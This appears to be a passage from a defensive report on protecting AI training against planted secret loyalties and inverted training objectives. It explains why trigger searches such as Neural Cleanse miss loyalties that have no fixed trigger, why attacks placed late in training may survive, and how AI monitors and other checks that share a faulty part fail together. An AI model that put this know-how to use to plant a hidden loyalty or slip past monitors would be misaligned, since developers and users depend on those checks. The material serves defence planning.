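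He expects attackers to use automated AI researchers, because training a secret loyalty into a model would probably be too difficult for one person. Defenders could then concentrate on reading what people ask these systems to do. That would not work against inversion, because anyone who can edit the right file can delete a minus sign without help.

Defenders who trace a secret loyalty to the person who planted it can have that person dismissed, prosecuted or barred from other AI companies, although Banerjee concedes that this works less well against states. They can do the same to someone who deliberately inverts a training objective. An accidental reversal has no culprit to remove, and the same kind of mistake can happen again in the next training run.

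Banerjee thinks the list of likely principals is short. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if defenders include every insider with access to the training infrastructure. At 20 prompts each, testing the 25 takes only 500 prompts. But a full inversion needn't favour anyone, and a conditional one may target a subject unrelated to the people on the list. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found that even having the right name may not be enough.

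Methods for finding triggers may not help either. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that Neural Cleanse, a standard detection method, exploits the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates in a model's decisions. If a loyalty has no fixed trigger, the method has nothing to reconstruct. The same would probably be true of a conditional inversion that depends on a broad topic.

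Banerjee also points out that a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive three more months of honest training. A full inversion probably wouldn't, because later training on the same kind of data would correct it on nearly every example. A conditional inversion on a rare topic might, because few later examples would correct it. An attacker would do best to act near the end, so developers have good reason to apply the strictest approval rules to the last stages of training and test the reference set again just before release.

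### Layers that share a faulty part

Since no single defence covers every route of attack, Banerjee and Aarne recommend using several, though extra defences help only if they fail for different reasons. One they include is AI control, which assumes that a model may be compromised and tries to detect and block harmful behaviour after release.

The following numbers are illustrative. Three checks each catch 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is

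0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If they share one faulty part, they may all miss the same attacks, and together they then miss 10%. It can't be more than 10%, because three checks can't all miss an attack more often than any one of them does.

Many real cases will lie between these extremes. Let c be the share of attacks that defeat the common part and so get past all three checks. On the other attacks, each check fails independently with probability m. Each check still misses 10% of attacks overall, so

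c + (1 − c)m = 0.1

and the share of attacks that all three miss is c + (1 − c)m³.

| Attacks that defeat the common part | Attacks that all three checks miss | Missed per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 |

If the checks share a fault that matters in only one attack in a hundred, the combination is about eleven times worse. The true risk may be higher, because the calculation treats attacks as random, while an attacker who knows how the checks work will choose an attack they are likely to miss.

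A mediocre check with its own code can therefore add more protection than a good one that shares the first check's faults. If the first check misses 10% of attacks, adding an independent one that catches only 60% reduces the share missed to 4%, while adding one that catches 90% but misses the same attacks as the first leaves it at 10%.

In a training pipeline, the shared part might be a data loader, a labelling guide, an administrator's account or the AI model that does the checking. The Singapore Consensus warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If one model reviews the code, judges the outputs and sorts the alarms, a single fault in that model could defeat three checks that look separate.

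### What the defences cost

The entries in this table are rough judgements, except where they give a measured figure.

| Defence | Engineering time | Computing | Model performance | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and approval | High, because people review each change | Almost none | No loss | Slower |
| Signatures and provenance | Moderate, mostly at the start | Almost none for hashes, but about as much as training itself to repeat the whole run | No loss | Slightly slower |
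| Monitoring of training | Moderate, for separate code and labels | Very little for a reference set | No loss | Pauses after false alarms |
| Evaluation | High for audits of hidden behaviour | Low for ordinary tests, high for trigger searches | No loss | Later releases |
| Safer objective | Moderate | Little | Weaker avoidance of the worst outcomes | Little effect |
| Tamper-resistant training | High | High | 10.6 points lost on unrelated knowledge in TAR's tests | Later changes to the model may be harder |

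Most of the time that approval takes is spent waiting for a reviewer. Suppose researchers make 40 changes a week to the files that set the objective, and a second person spends 15 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take ten hours. If each change also waits half a working day, the delays total 20 working days, although researchers can do other work while they wait. A company could reduce the delay by having someone on duty to review these files first.

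Checking a model against a reference set takes very little computing. Testing 1,000 checkpoints on 20 pairs of 500-token answers means processing 20 million tokens, while a large training run may use ten trillion. Processing a token takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on it, so the tests would add less than a millionth to the computing used in the run.

Searching thoroughly for a hidden condition is far more expensive. Banerjee suggests that developers with tamper-proof training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. By the same rule of thumb, this would add about $33 million to a run that used $100 million of computing. It might also find a conditional inversion, because the training data must include the topic. But the developers would need to recognise the wrong answers, which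 would match the stored labels if someone had swapped the labels on that topic.

Tamper-resistant training also takes a lot of computing. TAR runs 750 rounds with 64 steps of simulated attack in each, or 48,000 steps in addition to the work of calculating the updates it keeps. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, filtering the data in advance took little computing and caused little loss of ability, so it looks like the better trade-off for developers worried about dangerous knowledge.
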